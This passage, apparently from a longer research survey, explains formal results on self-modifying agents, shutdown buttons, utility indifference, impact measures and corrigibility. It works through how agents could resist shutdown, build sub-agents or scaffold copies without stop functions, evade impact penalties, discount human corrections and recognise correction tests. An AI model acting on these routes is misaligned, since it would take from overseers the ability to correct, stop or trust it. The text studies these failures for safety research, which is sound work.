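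The agent's behaviour depends on how it calculates the value Q of an action a. Let h and h′ be the histories before and after a, and let E denote expected value. V(h′; π) is the value of everything that follows h′ if policy π chooses the later actions.

- Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[u_next(h′) + γV(h′; π)]
- Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[u_now(h′) + γV(h′; π)]
- Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[u_now(h′) + γV(h′; π_next)]

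A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function throughout, but assumes its current policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but takes into account that the modified policy will choose its later actions.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. Its utility at each step is the reward it has just received. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens.

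Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent earns an average reward of 0.6 per step when it plays properly. Continuing to play properly is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. After the command, all moves are equally good by the new function, so suppose the agent plays carelessly and averages 0.1 per step. By the original function, the change is worth 0.6 for the current move plus 0.9 × (0.1 × 10) for the rest, or 1.5.

| Agent | Its value for playing on | Its value for the change | Result |
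|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Makes the change |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Is indifferent, so may make the change |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps its utility function |

After the change, the hedonistic agent has no use for chess. Everitt and colleagues suggest that, in the worst case, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. Better foresight wouldn't help, because the agent would make the change even if it took its modified policy into account. The ignorant agent judges by the right utility function but can't predict how a modification will affect its later choices, so it might damage its own circuits out of indifference.

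"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" concludes that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. The theorem assumes that the agent's initial policy is optimal by this evaluation, and that neither its utility function nor its predictions depend directly on which modifications it has made. Under these assumptions, every later policy the agent adopts will choose actions that are as good as those the initial policy would have chosen, judged by the original utility function.

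To prove this, suppose the agent considers a new policy that would act worse than the initial one after some possible observation. Adopting it would lower the expected value, and the agent could keep the initial policy instead, so an optimal agent doesn't adopt it. The next version of the agent is therefore optimal too, and the same argument applies to its choice.

A realistic agent may still modify itself, for example by adopting a policy that does the same things with less computation, or one that would act badly only in situations it will never reach. Its designers don't need to make its utility function penalise self-modification, and a general penalty would also rule out harmless speed-ups.

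In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) had already proved a related result for an agent that changes its policy only for a strict improvement. If its current policy is the best available, no strict improvement exists, so it keeps both its policy and its utility function. Under this rule, the ignorant chess agent would keep its utility function, because its calculation comes out at 6 either way. But if it overestimated the value of the change even slightly, it would make the change. Everitt and colleagues' theorem for realistic agents doesn't depend on how the agent breaks ties.

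Hibbard argued that the result still allows an agent to improve its predictions. He reasoned that an agent can't judge a better way of predicting by looking ahead with its existing one, so it has to look back at which predictions fit its history, and the model already includes that kind of learning.

None of this stops the chess agent from tampering with the chess program. Its original utility function is the reward it receives, so if it could make the program send a reward of 1 at every step, even a realistic agent would value that at 10. Everitt and colleagues say their theorem doesn't cover this case. Hibbard's main proposal addresses it by defining utility over the agent's learned model of the world rather than over its raw observations. In one example, an agent scores a point each time it correctly guesses the next state of a variable. It averages 0.875 points if it observes the variable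 accurately and 0.5 if it feeds itself false observations, so it has a reason to keep observing accurately. Hibbard showed this for two small examples but didn't prove it in general.

The realistic agent's attachment to its current goal causes problems beyond the resistance to correction that Soares and colleagues described. If its designers meant it to refine its goal as it learned more about what people want, it has a reason to modify itself to stop doing so, because it judges any change to its goal by the goal it has now. It may also remove a routine that makes it explore, since exploring usually lowers the utility it expects. So an agent can meet Everitt and colleagues' condition for harmless self-modification and still not be corrigible.

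### Agents that optimise imperfectly

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent always picks the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) showed that an almost perfect agent may be substantially less safe than a perfect one.

They define an ε-optimiser as an agent whose choice is worth at most ε less than the best one, in expected discounted utility. If a self-modifying agent meets this standard at the start, the expected loss from its modifications, measured from step t onwards, is at most

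min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

If γ is again 0.9 and ε is 0.01, an agent can lose at most 10. The limit on the loss is about 0.1 after 22 steps and about 1 after 44. After 66 steps, it no longer rules out the maximum loss. With γ = 0.99, the limit rises more slowly but still reaches the maximum possible loss after a little over 900 steps.

The cause is discounting, which makes a loss 66 steps away count for about a thousandth of its full size today, so a plan that ruins everything from then on can look almost perfect now. To show that an agent can come close to the limit, Tětek and colleagues construct a chain of policies, each handing over to the next, that act well up to a certain step and badly forever after. In the chess example, the agent could adopt a chain that plays properly for 66 moves and then deliberately loses every game. The agent would calculate on the first move that this reduces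 the value by less than 0.01.

For comparison, they consider an ε-optimiser that can't modify itself. They assume that its error stays within ε in every situation it reaches, so its loss stays at 0.01 however long it runs. Self-modification can remove this limit, because the agent may replace itself with a version whose error exceeds ε in some situations.

The maximum loss from imperfect knowledge does not grow with time, unlike the loss from imperfect optimisation. Suppose an agent optimises perfectly with γ = 0.9. If its utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most 0.2 out of 10. If instead its probabilities for what it will observe next are off by up to 0.01, it can lose up to about 1.65, which is far more than the imperfect optimiser loses at first. These agents always take the best action according to their slightly wrong knowledge, so they have no reason to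 adopt a policy that looks worse by the same knowledge.

Setting ε to zero recovers Everitt and colleagues' theorem, except that, as Tětek and colleagues note, the result holds only with probability one rather than in every possible case. This makes no difference over a finite number of steps, because both models assume that every observation always has some chance of occurring.

The limits describe the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would decline this fast. The limits also assume that people never correct the agent, and correction could make a large difference. If someone tested the agent every 22 steps and replaced any version that was no longer within 0.01 of the best, the loss from its modifications couldn't get far above 0.1 before the next test. The test would have to measure how good the agent's choices are over the long run, which may be as hard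 as making those choices well.

### Changing the learning machinery

An agent can keep its goal and still lose the ability to learn from its data. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) divides the changes an agent can make to its learning machinery along five axes.

| Axis | What an edit changes | Example in the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | How the agent learns | A different training schedule |
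| Representational | Which predictors it can express | A store of retrieved code templates |
| Architectural | How its parts connect | A planner and a separate checker |
| Substrate | The machine and memory it runs on | New hardware |
| Metacognitive | How it selects and approves edits | A new acceptance rule |

The agent in Wang and colleagues' model makes an edit when it can prove, from the evidence it has, that the edit immediately raises its utility. This is much easier to prove than the Gödel machine's condition, since the agent may only need to compute and compare two scores. But this condition does not account for the edit's effect on later learning. An edit can raise present utility while weakening the conditions for learning anything reliable from the data. Wang and colleagues call this conflict the utility-learning tension.

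Their main example is a predictor that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes. It computes a polynomial, such as 3x² − 2x + 1, and uses the sign of the result to choose the class. The coding agent might use such a predictor to judge whether a repair will fail based on its size. The agent can raise the polynomial's degree, its highest power of x, by one at a time. All the old polynomials remain available after each increase, so the best fit to the existing data cannot get worse.

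However, a more flexible family of predictors can also fit chance patterns in the data. Learning theory measures flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a family can label in every possible way. A polynomial of degree d can change sign at most d times, so it can produce any labelling of d + 1 points but can't produce alternating labels on d + 2. The family's VC dimension, or capacity, is therefore d + 1.

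Let K be the capacity. To get within a margin ε of the best predictor in the family, with probability at least 1 − δ and whatever the source of the data, a learner needs a number of examples that grows roughly as

m ∝ (K + ln(1/δ))/ε²

The formula leaves out a constant and some slowly growing factors, so only the way the figures below grow is meaningful. They use 1 for the constant and these factors, and 0.05 for both ε and δ.

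| Degree | Capacity | Examples needed for a 5-point margin | Margin with 5,600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2,000 | 3 percentage points |
| 10 | 11 | 5,600 | 5 percentage points |
| 100 | 101 | 41,600 | 14 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 401,600 | 42 percentage points |

A margin of 42 points guarantees almost nothing, since a coin toss is wrong only half the time. On this scale, each extra degree requires another 400 examples. If a coding agent added a degree every night and received 100 bug reports a day, each edit would leave it another 300 examples short of the number required, even as its fit to past reports improved or stayed the same.

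Wang and colleagues prove that this kind of guarantee survives self-modification if and only if all the families of predictors the agent could reach under its own rule for accepting edits have finite capacity when combined. For example, if an agent uses one fixed predictor at a time but can switch to any other, the combined family has unlimited capacity, even though the agent's capacity is zero at every moment.

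They also prove that capacity can grow without limit, but this result assumes that the agent's utility includes a bonus for capacity. An agent that values only fit would stop sooner on a fixed set of data. With n different examples, a polynomial of degree n − 1 can already label them all correctly, so a higher degree would not improve the fit. But by then the capacity equals the number of examples, and the guarantee is already worthless.

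Taken literally, the finite-capacity condition excludes very little on real computers. A file of b bits can select among at most 2ᵇ predictors, and a family of that size has a capacity of at most b. If the coding agent could edit only a one-megabyte file, its capacity from those edits would be at most 8 million. On the scale of the table, a capacity of 8 million would require 3.2 billion examples. For existing agents, the size of the capacity relative to the data therefore matters more than whether it is finite.

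Wang and colleagues propose accepting a modification only if it meets two conditions. First, the error on separate validation data must fall by at least 2ε_V + τ, where ε_V is the largest likely gap between measured and true error, and τ is the improvement the designers want to guarantee. Second, every new predictor must belong to a family whose capacity limit the designers fixed before looking at the validation data. The old version's measured error could be too high by ε_V and the new version's too low by the same amount, but the true error would still fall by at least τ.

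The rule can reject large measured improvements. With a capacity of 11 and 5,600 validation examples, ε_V is about 0.05 on the same rough scale, so the agent would reject an edit that cut the measured error from 20 to 12 percent. Reducing ε_V to 0.01 would take about 140,000 examples. The rule also limits the number of edits the agent can accept. If the true error starts at 30 percent, the lowest achievable error is 10 percent, and τ is 2 percentage points, that limit is ten.

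The five axes don't all affect capacity. Changing the training method doesn't change the family of predictors, so it can't restore a guarantee lost to unlimited capacity. Architectural edits matter because they change which predictors are available. Moving to an equivalent computer changes the speed of learning but not the number of examples needed. Moving to one with too little memory can prevent learning even when capacity is low. For example, rules of the form "answer yes if x is at least k" have a capacity of 1, but a machine with a fixed number of internal states can't keep track of every possible k.

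On the metacognitive axis, the two gates work only if the agent can't weaken them. Wang and colleagues say the gates must be fixed, enforced from outside, or subject to a further rule that preserves the capacity limit. They don't claim to have solved the regress that the last option creates. Separate limits on each axis may also fail to limit the combination if the agent edits several axes at once.

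These guarantees hold for any source of data, which makes the condition stricter than many real tasks require. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks often generalise far better than such worst-case theory predicts, so a coding agent that exceeds the limit may still learn well. Their results also assume that examples come independently from a source that doesn't change, but a coding agent's repairs affect which bugs appear next. Nobody has a practical way to measure the joint capacity of a language model, its tools and its memory.

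### Whether later correction still works

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, apply the same reasoning to safety. They argue that a self-modifying agent must remain "teachable", meaning that after any permitted series of edits it can still take in corrections and generalise from them. An agent could pass every behavioural test while becoming harder to correct, because these tests show only how it acts now.

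Part of their argument is statistical. People can supply only a limited number of corrections, and if the agent's capacity grows too large for that number, the agent may treat each correction as a special case. A coding agent told not to bypass one permission check might stop bypassing that check but continue to bypass others. On the rough scale used above, 100 corrections guarantee a margin of 22 percentage points at a capacity of 2 and 37 points at a capacity of 11, but guarantee nothing at a capacity of 101.

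Losing the guarantee means that correction might stop working, but the capacity theorem doesn't establish that it will. The theorem shows only that the learner would fail on some source of data, and people's corrections may be much easier to learn from than that source. The success of large neural networks is also evidence that capacity alone is a poor guide to how well they generalise from limited data.

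The 2026 argument also covers failures in which capacity doesn't grow. An agent might discard a concept that its corrections depend on, such as consent or deception, because the concept doesn't help it earn reward. A limit on capacity would not prevent this and could encourage it. The two-gate guarantee compares the final predictor with the best one in the agent's final family, so the agent can meet the guarantee even if that family no longer contains the behaviour people want.

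The agent might also change how much weight it gives to corrections. If each edit halves that weight, then after ten edits a correction has about a thousandth of its original effect, although the agent still processes every one. This is how Wang and colleagues answer the objection that continued training is enough to keep an agent correctable. Their five axes here include memory and the reward system in place of the architecture and substrate axes of 2025.

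Their experiment offers little support for any of these mechanisms. They trained two versions of a small classifier, one up to a fixed limit on the sum of its update sizes and the other well past that limit, then gave both the same corrections. The table shows averages, each followed by its spread.

| Measure | Training stopped at the limit | Training continued |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | 0.917 ± 0.004 | 0.915 ± 0.005 |
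| Gap between test and training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Gain from corrections | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |

The gain from corrections fell by about 12 percent, but the difference of 0.0006 is small compared with the spread. The family of predictors also stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't test the argument about growing capacity. Wang and colleagues present it as a toy illustration and emphasise that the measures of correction all moved in the same direction.

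Everitt and colleagues' results give a better reason for concern. A realistic agent, whatever its capacity, has a motive to stop learning from people if that learning would change its goal. Wang and colleagues suggest a direct check that would not require measuring capacity, in which the agent receives a fixed set of corrections after each edit and testers see how far its behaviour changes on new cases. An agent that recognised the check could respond to those corrections and ignore later ones, so the testers would need to vary the set and prevent the agent from accessing it.

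## Formal safety conditions that sub-agents can break

A test of how an agent responds to corrections covers only that agent. If a coding agent has given half its work to sub-agents, people also need to know whether the sub-agents will accept corrections. Many formal safety conditions have this gap because they apply to one agent and not to whatever it builds.

### Shutdown behaviour that doesn't carry over

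Soares and colleagues tried to close the gap by requiring a corrigible agent to create only corrigible agents. They then looked for a utility function that would produce this behaviour in a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. In their model, the agent takes an action a₁, people either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes the result, o, and takes a second action a₂. The programmers have one utility function for normal work, U_N, and another that rewards safe shutdown, U_S. They want to combine these into a single function U under which the agent:

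- shuts down if people press the button
- has no reason to prevent them from pressing it
- has no reason to make them press it
- builds sub-agents and successors only if those also obey shutdown commands
- otherwise maximises U_N

Simply switching from U_N to U_S when people press the button doesn't work. If normal work is worth 100 and shutting down is worth 10, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 200, it gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something harmful. Utility indifference, a technique developed by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, adds a correction f that makes the two cases equally valuable:

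U = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if people don't press the button

U = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if they do

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

By the time people press the button, the agent has already taken a₁ and f is a fixed number, so it chooses its second action by U_S alone and shuts down. Before that, it expects the same utility whether or not they press the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it would not give up any U_N to change the probability of a press.

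The same theorem means the agent has no reason to pass on its shutdown behaviour. In the paper's example, an agent starts a construction project and writes the software to control the heavy machinery. Suppose making the machinery respond to the shutdown button lowers U_N by 1, and machinery that kept running after a shutdown would be a disaster with a value of −1,000,000 under U_S.

| | Machinery obeys the button | Machinery ignores it |
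|---|---|---|
| U_N if people don't press | 99 | 100 |
| U_S if people press | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Correction f | 99 | 1,000,100 |
| Total if people press | 99 | 100 |

The correction compensates the agent for the whole disaster, so the agent chooses the machinery that ignores the button, no matter how small the saving or how large the disaster. Soares and colleagues apply the same result to an agent that acquires hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its own code.

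The entry *Utility indifference* in the online reference work Arbital includes in the definition that the AI should want to keep the switch even when it can modify itself. The formula above doesn't meet this requirement. Armstrong's version avoids the failure with the machinery, but it makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, so the agent takes bad gambles.

The formula also gives the agent a reason to build devices that press the button. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. But if the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the formula gives the plan a value of 10. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this. They were less hopeful about inheritance, because compensating the agent for what it loses in a shutdown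 is central to the method.

They also doubted that a penalty for building agents without shutdown buttons would be enough, since an agent with a reason to build one could search for designs the penalty didn't cover. They could not require the agent to pass on its shutdown behaviour no matter what, because it might then use enormous resources checking and rechecking that everything it had built would shut down.

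*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes agents that avoid creating some kinds of unstoppable sub-agent but have no incentive to put a stop function in one that builds only car engines. It suggests two remedies. The first is for society to ensure that the cheapest components for building sub-agents come with stop functions. This would work even on the agent in the table, which picks whichever option is better for normal work. The second is to rely on the agent to keep some control over its sub-agents, since it will usually want to be able to stop them or give them new tasks. But that control belongs to the parent agent, so if people shut the parent down first, they may have no way to stop the engine builder.

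### Impact measures and the agent they leave out

Designers can also try to limit how much an agent changes the world. An impact measure quantifies this change, and the agent loses reward in proportion to it. One such measure, attainable utility, tracks the agent's ability to achieve goals other than its own. If an agent suddenly becomes able to achieve many different goals, it has probably gained power.

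For one such goal, R, let V(s) be the discounted reward that agent A could expect from state s if it pursued R as well as possible from then on. Let s′ be a baseline state. The penalty D and the agent's objective are

D = |V(s) − V(s′)|

objective = R₀ − ωD

where R₀ is the agent's own reward and ω sets the weight of the penalty. With several goals, the penalty combines the changes in each. Under the inaction baseline, s′ is the state the world would be in if A had done nothing from the start.

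V depends on what A could do, whichever other agents are present. Armstrong argued in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) that A can therefore escape much of the penalty by building a sub-agent. In the main example, A is a robot on a grid and earns a reward of 1 when any robot reaches a blue button. The measured goal R is for a robot to reach a red button. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the penalty counts only increases in V.

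A starts eight moves from the red button, so V(s′) is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The short route to the blue button takes nine moves but passes beside the red one. If the weight on the penalty is large, A avoids that route and takes a winding one of 28 moves, which earns it 0.9²⁸, or about 0.05. A could instead build a second robot and send it along the short route. If building takes five turns, the second robot reaches the blue button after 14 turns, and A earns about 0.23.

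| Robot beside the red button | V for A | Penalty D |
|---|---|---|
| A itself | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| A sub-agent that obeys A | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| A sub-agent that ignores A | 0.43 | 0 |

The sub-agent could reach the red button in one move, but if it ignores A's orders, A is still eight moves away. Building the sub-agent doesn't have to raise V either, because A can hard-wire it to do nothing until it sees that A isn't pursuing R. V describes what would happen if A did pursue R, so the sub-agent adds nothing to A's measured ability.

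The penalty still discourages A and the sub-agent from achieving R. If the sub-agent were going to press the red button, A could achieve R just by waiting, so V would rise. But the penalty no longer keeps the pair from gaining the ability to achieve R, and preventing that was most of its purpose as a limit on power.

Penalties for losing ability are more robust under the inaction baseline. Suppose A is 15 moves from the red button and can make a sub-agent mobile only by giving it A's own legs. If the sub-agent won't obey A, A's V falls from about 0.21 to 0, and A is penalized for the loss. A can avoid the penalty by building a sub-agent that obeys it, but then A keeps the ability. A measure meant to keep many future states within the agent's reach can therefore still work when the agent creates sub-agents.

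Another version, the stepwise baseline, compares each action with doing nothing for that one turn. This makes evasion easier. Once A has built its sub-agent, it can do nothing forever and incur no further penalty, whatever the sub-agent does. An earlier post by Armstrong, *Appendix*, illustrates this with squares that permanently give a robot the power to teleport. A robot two moves from such a square needs a third move to teleport to the red button, so its V is 0.9³, or about 0.73. Moving one step closer would raise V to 0.81, so if the penalty is heavy enough, the robot stays where it is. It builds a sub-agent, stands still, and lets the sub-agent become powerful.

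Because the penalty depends on A's possible future actions, A can also evade it without a sub-agent, by partially modifying itself to restrict those actions. If the grid robot disabled its own ability to turn while walking, it could go straight past the red button without ever being able to reach it. This modification removes an ability that A never meant to use.

An obvious repair is to include the sub-agent's abilities in the penalty. Armstrong objects that this first requires defining a sub-agent. Agent A could get the same result by rolling a boulder at the blue button, and it makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn. A robot with a fixed program differs from a boulder in many ways, but it won't change course either.

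A commenter on *Appendix* replied that it should be possible to formalise an agent's own power robustly, so the problem comes from a design choice rather than from the difficulty of specifying human values. One later design measures A's ability to achieve its own goal instead of other goals. A sub-agent that kept this measure low would also keep A from achieving its goal, so A would have much less reason to build it.

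Ofer, a contributor to these discussions, first pointed out a possible way around that too under the stepwise baseline, and Armstrong described how it would work. A programs the sub-agent to hold A back for one turn if A finishes it on schedule, and to start work at once if A finishes it a turn late. Useful work then begins at the same time whether A keeps building or pauses, so no step of the construction appears to raise A's ability. The trick requires precise control over timing, and a better baseline might defeat it, but it shows how a clever agent could get around a penalty that refers to its own options.

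These results also give reason to doubt that agents will keep control of their sub-agents out of self-interest. A penalty on gaining power gives A a reason to build a sub-agent it can't command. If people rely on A to relay their orders, a penalty intended to make A safer could leave them with less control than before.

### An agent that is neutral about its own shutdown

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, which avoids putting a value on shutdown. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent has no preference between two trajectories of different lengths, even if one of them is improved. This differs from ordinary indifference, in which the slightest improvement to one option would make the agent prefer it.

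In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can either let people shut it down or spend a paperclip's worth of effort resisting.

| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Life of one step | 1 paperclip, probability 0.9 | 0 paperclips, probability 0.1 |
| Life of two steps | 3 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 2 paperclips, probability 0.9 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of life, and allowing shutdown is better in both rows. Thornley proves that such an agent, if it also meets some conditions that competent agents should satisfy, never makes sacrifices to shift probability from one length of life to another. It therefore never resists shutdown when some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good for every possible length of life and better for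 at least one. Thornley expects this condition to hold in almost all situations, because resistance uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could use for its goal.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) trains this behaviour with a reward function that penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. In Thornley's account, the agent also can't observe or remember the lengths it chose before, so it has to choose at random. The paper covers simple reinforcement-learning agents and language models.

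Thornley accepts that such an agent might create new agents that resist shutdown, since they could help it make paperclips. But he replies that the easiest way to make a capable new agent is to copy all the parameters, and an exact copy would also be neutral about shutdown. To make a capable agent that wasn't neutral, the original would probably have to set up a training process, and it would then face the problem of getting the new agent to do what it wants. People could also watch for this kind of project more easily than for every possible form of resistance.

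This argument works best for copies and trained successors. A coding agent can make a narrow sub-agent without training, by writing a new prompt. If that prompt includes an instruction to keep working through interruptions, that might be enough to change how the sub-agent responds to a shutdown request. The sub-agent could also be an ordinary script that restarts itself whenever someone stops it.

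An exact copy may also keep running after the original stops. Suppose an agent values paperclips that its sub-agents make after its own shutdown, and that a sub-agent without a stop function would make five. With a sub-agent that stops when its parent does, the total might be 1 paperclip if the parent's life is short and 3 if it is long. With the persistent sub-agent, the totals would be 6 and 8. Since both totals are higher, an agent that is perfectly neutral about its own shutdown would build the persistent sub-agent. This doesn't contradict Thornley's theorem, because the parent gives up no paperclips by building it, whether its life is short or long.

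Thornley considers a similar case, in which an agent happens to build a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button. Thornley's solution is to give people several ways to shut the agent down. With sub-agents, people would need ways to shut down each one. Thornley sets aside the wider requirement that an agent pass on its corrigibility to the sub-agents it creates, as does Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026).

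Thorstad doubts that the standard arguments show that shutdown resistance is likely in cases that matter for human survival. For example, an agent might care about human welfare as well as its task, so self-preservation need not serve its goals overall. But an agent can fail to pass on a stop function even if it has no urge to survive. The agent with the construction machinery doesn't object to being stopped, and leaves out the stop function only because adding it takes some resources. Thorstad's point helps if the agent's ordinary goal gives weight to people's wish for machinery they can stop, since the agent would then give up at least a small amount of resources to provide it. Thorstad also argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. Extending them to every sub-agent could reduce it further.

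### Forbidding self-modification

Some of these problems would disappear if an AI never changed itself. Yudkowsky calls such a design a known-algorithm non-self-improving agent. People would build it from algorithms they understand and monitor what it works on. They would give up whatever it might gain by improving itself, but it could still be powerful if it ran on a large enough computing cluster. The agent in use would remain the one people had tested, so they would not need a theory of which self-modifications are safe.

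Banning only self-modification would not secure this. Suppose the coding agent may not edit its own scaffold but can still write software. It could copy the scaffold into a new folder, delete the instruction to stop on request, and run the result. The original would be unchanged, but a less corrigible version would be running alongside it. The ban would also prevent the grid robot from disabling its own turning, but it could still build the second robot.

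Extending the ban to creating agents brings back the difficulty with the boulder. A coding agent's job is to write programs, and many useful programs act on their own. A script that restarts a web service after a crash helps the engineers who asked for it, but the same script would undo a shutdown if it were pointed at the agent's own process. A rule against every program that keeps running would stop much of the agent's ordinary work, and a rule against "agents" would depend on how someone defined the word.

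People can more easily restrict what an agent needs to build a capable successor. They could refuse it access to training runs, rented computers and its own weights, and let it start only sub-agents from a fixed list, with prompts and permissions that people have written. This would leave it the narrow sub-agents that are easiest to check. The surrounding system would have to enforce the restrictions, because an agent that could edit the list could add anything to it. Without such limits, forbidding self-modification would have little effect, because the agent could build the new version of itself as a separate agent.

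Language models are only partly "known algorithms". Engineers know the algorithm that trained the weights, but they can't predict everything the model will do by inspecting the weights. Freezing the model keeps earlier test results relevant, but it doesn't help engineers understand how the model works.

### Which later system is the same agent

A rule that applies to "the agent" needs a way to identify the agent after it has changed. For ordinary software, people use version records and deployment logs for this. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, asks what happens when a system can edit the tests by which it recognises itself.

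Perrier represents the system's operations as linear maps on its possible states. U updates the system, D distinguishes its features, and R produces its description of itself. For two operations X and Y, the commutator [X, Y] = XY − YX is zero when their order makes no difference. If R is built out of D and operations that commute with U, then

[U, R] = Σⱼ Aⱼ[U, D]Bⱼ

for some operations Aⱼ and Bⱼ. So if updating interferes with the way the system tells its features apart, it will usually interfere with the system's self-description too, unless the terms happen to cancel.

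For example, let the state be a pair of scores, 70 for accuracy and 40 for speed. The self-description keeps the first score and replaces the second with 0, and the update swaps the two scores. Describing and then updating gives (70, 0) and then (0, 70). Updating and then describing gives (40, 70) and then (40, 0). The results differ, so updating the old description doesn't produce the description of the updated state.

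Perrier looks for a part of the system's state that both the update and the tests preserve, which could secure the system's identity from within. In the example, the only candidates are the whole state and nothing at all, and neither could distinguish this system from another. Its identity then depends on something outside the system that people choose to hold fixed. In the Gödel machine, for instance, Perrier argues that this role is played by the fixed background against which the machine proves that a change is beneficial.

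The algebra doesn't show that editing the tests causes the trouble. In the example, the test always keeps the score in first place and the update changes only the scores it reads, yet their order still matters. An ordinary update to a system's features could therefore produce the same mathematical result as an update to its tests. Perrier's more general point is that a system that can rewrite its own standard for being "the same" can't use that standard to settle whether it is the same. That point doesn't depend on the algebra.

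The question becomes practical when an agent splits. Suppose the coding agent makes two copies, one rewrites its tests, and each then passes its own test for being the original. Perrier argues that choosing between them requires an outside rule. A shutdown order may not require that choice, though. If people have records of which process started which, the order can cover every process descended from the original, including both copies and their sub-agents. This works only if the agents can't start unrecorded processes.

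## Arguments about which improvements an AI would choose

The need to restrict an AI's routes to improvement depends partly on whether the AI would have a reason to take them. Omohundro (2009) argued in *AGI-08 Talk* that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would have one. An ordinary action helps an agent's goal once, but a better algorithm or a faster rate of learning helps with everything the agent does from then on. An agent that picks actions for their effect on its goal will therefore rate such changes highly, whatever the goal is. Omohundro (2016) gave the example of a chess-playing AI in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. The AI should improve its algorithms if that would make it play better, and copy itself if copies would let it play more.

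Omohundro doubted that designers could prevent an AI from modifying itself. He argued that an AI without access to its own machine code would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If designers made it averse to editing its code, it might build other agents to run the computations it couldn't do itself. It might also add a layer of interpreted code on top of the fixed code and edit only that layer.

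The same reasoning gives an AI reason to be cautious, because a change that slightly altered its goal would have effects that last just as long. Omohundro therefore expected an AI to study itself closely before changing much, and to state its goal explicitly if its designers had left it implicit in an algorithm. He allowed for three unusual cases in which an AI would change its goal on purpose. The goal might refer to the AI's own utility function, the AI might delete parts of the goal it never expected to use in order to save storage, or it might give itself a desire for revenge even to its own detriment and show this to a rival as a deterrent.

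*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, also predicts that AIs able to improve themselves probably will. Today's AIs can't remake themselves at will because they understand their own weights no better than people understand their own neurons. Once they can, they will correct whatever they consider a flaw at the time. An AI with something like curiosity might decide to replace it with a calculation of the value of new information. Such an AI isn't trying to keep all its present goals, so arguments that assume goal preservation apply to it only loosely.

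### An economic model of an AI that declines to build a rival

Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, used economic theory to examine when the need for caution would prevail. The model starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that takes over all the world's resources to make paperclips. In the model's "jungle" economy, stronger agents take what weaker ones have. People's strengths range from 0 to 1, and the AI starts at 0 but can use resources to become stronger.

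Let f(s) be the resources that people of strength s hold, and c(y) the cost to the AI of reaching strength y. After taking everything from people weaker than y, it has this much left for paperclips:

∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

The AI gains by growing stronger as long as the next person's resources are worth more than the extra cost of overpowering them. Suppose total resources are 1, everyone has an equal share, and c(y) is the cost of overpowering a fraction y of people. If c(y) = y²/4, the AI overpowers everyone, spends 0.25 and keeps 0.75. If c(y) = y², it stops at half and keeps 0.25, because overpowering everyone would leave it with no net gain.

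Gans then changes his assumptions so that an AI can improve itself only by starting other AIs with specialised goals, and can gain power only by starting a specialist in gaining power. If a paperclip AI started such a specialist, the specialist would soon become the stronger of the two, take the paperclip AI's resources and use them to gain more power, leaving none for paperclips. The paperclip AI therefore never starts one. It does start research specialists, for example to find new materials for paperclips, because they can't take anything from it and have the same reason not to start a power specialist.

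The paperclip AI could try giving the specialist the goal of gathering resources, handing them over and then stopping. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain it had gathered enough power or that nobody would need it again. Switching itself off would be irreversible, so it would carry on and use resources its maker wanted for paperclips.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that an AI can't improve itself directly. Gans acknowledges that the danger returns if a single AI can keep learning while holding itself to its original goal. VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, a plain-language version, adds that it also returns if the AI can solve the control problem with perfect confidence. Existing coding agents do change their own tools and memory without starting another AI with its own goal. Research specialists probably wouldn't be powerless either, since a research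 agent with a command line and an internet connection can acquire a good deal. The model's contrast between the two kinds of sub-agent remains plausible, because an agent has much less to lose from a narrow helper it can starve of resources than from one it can't.

### Salib's argument

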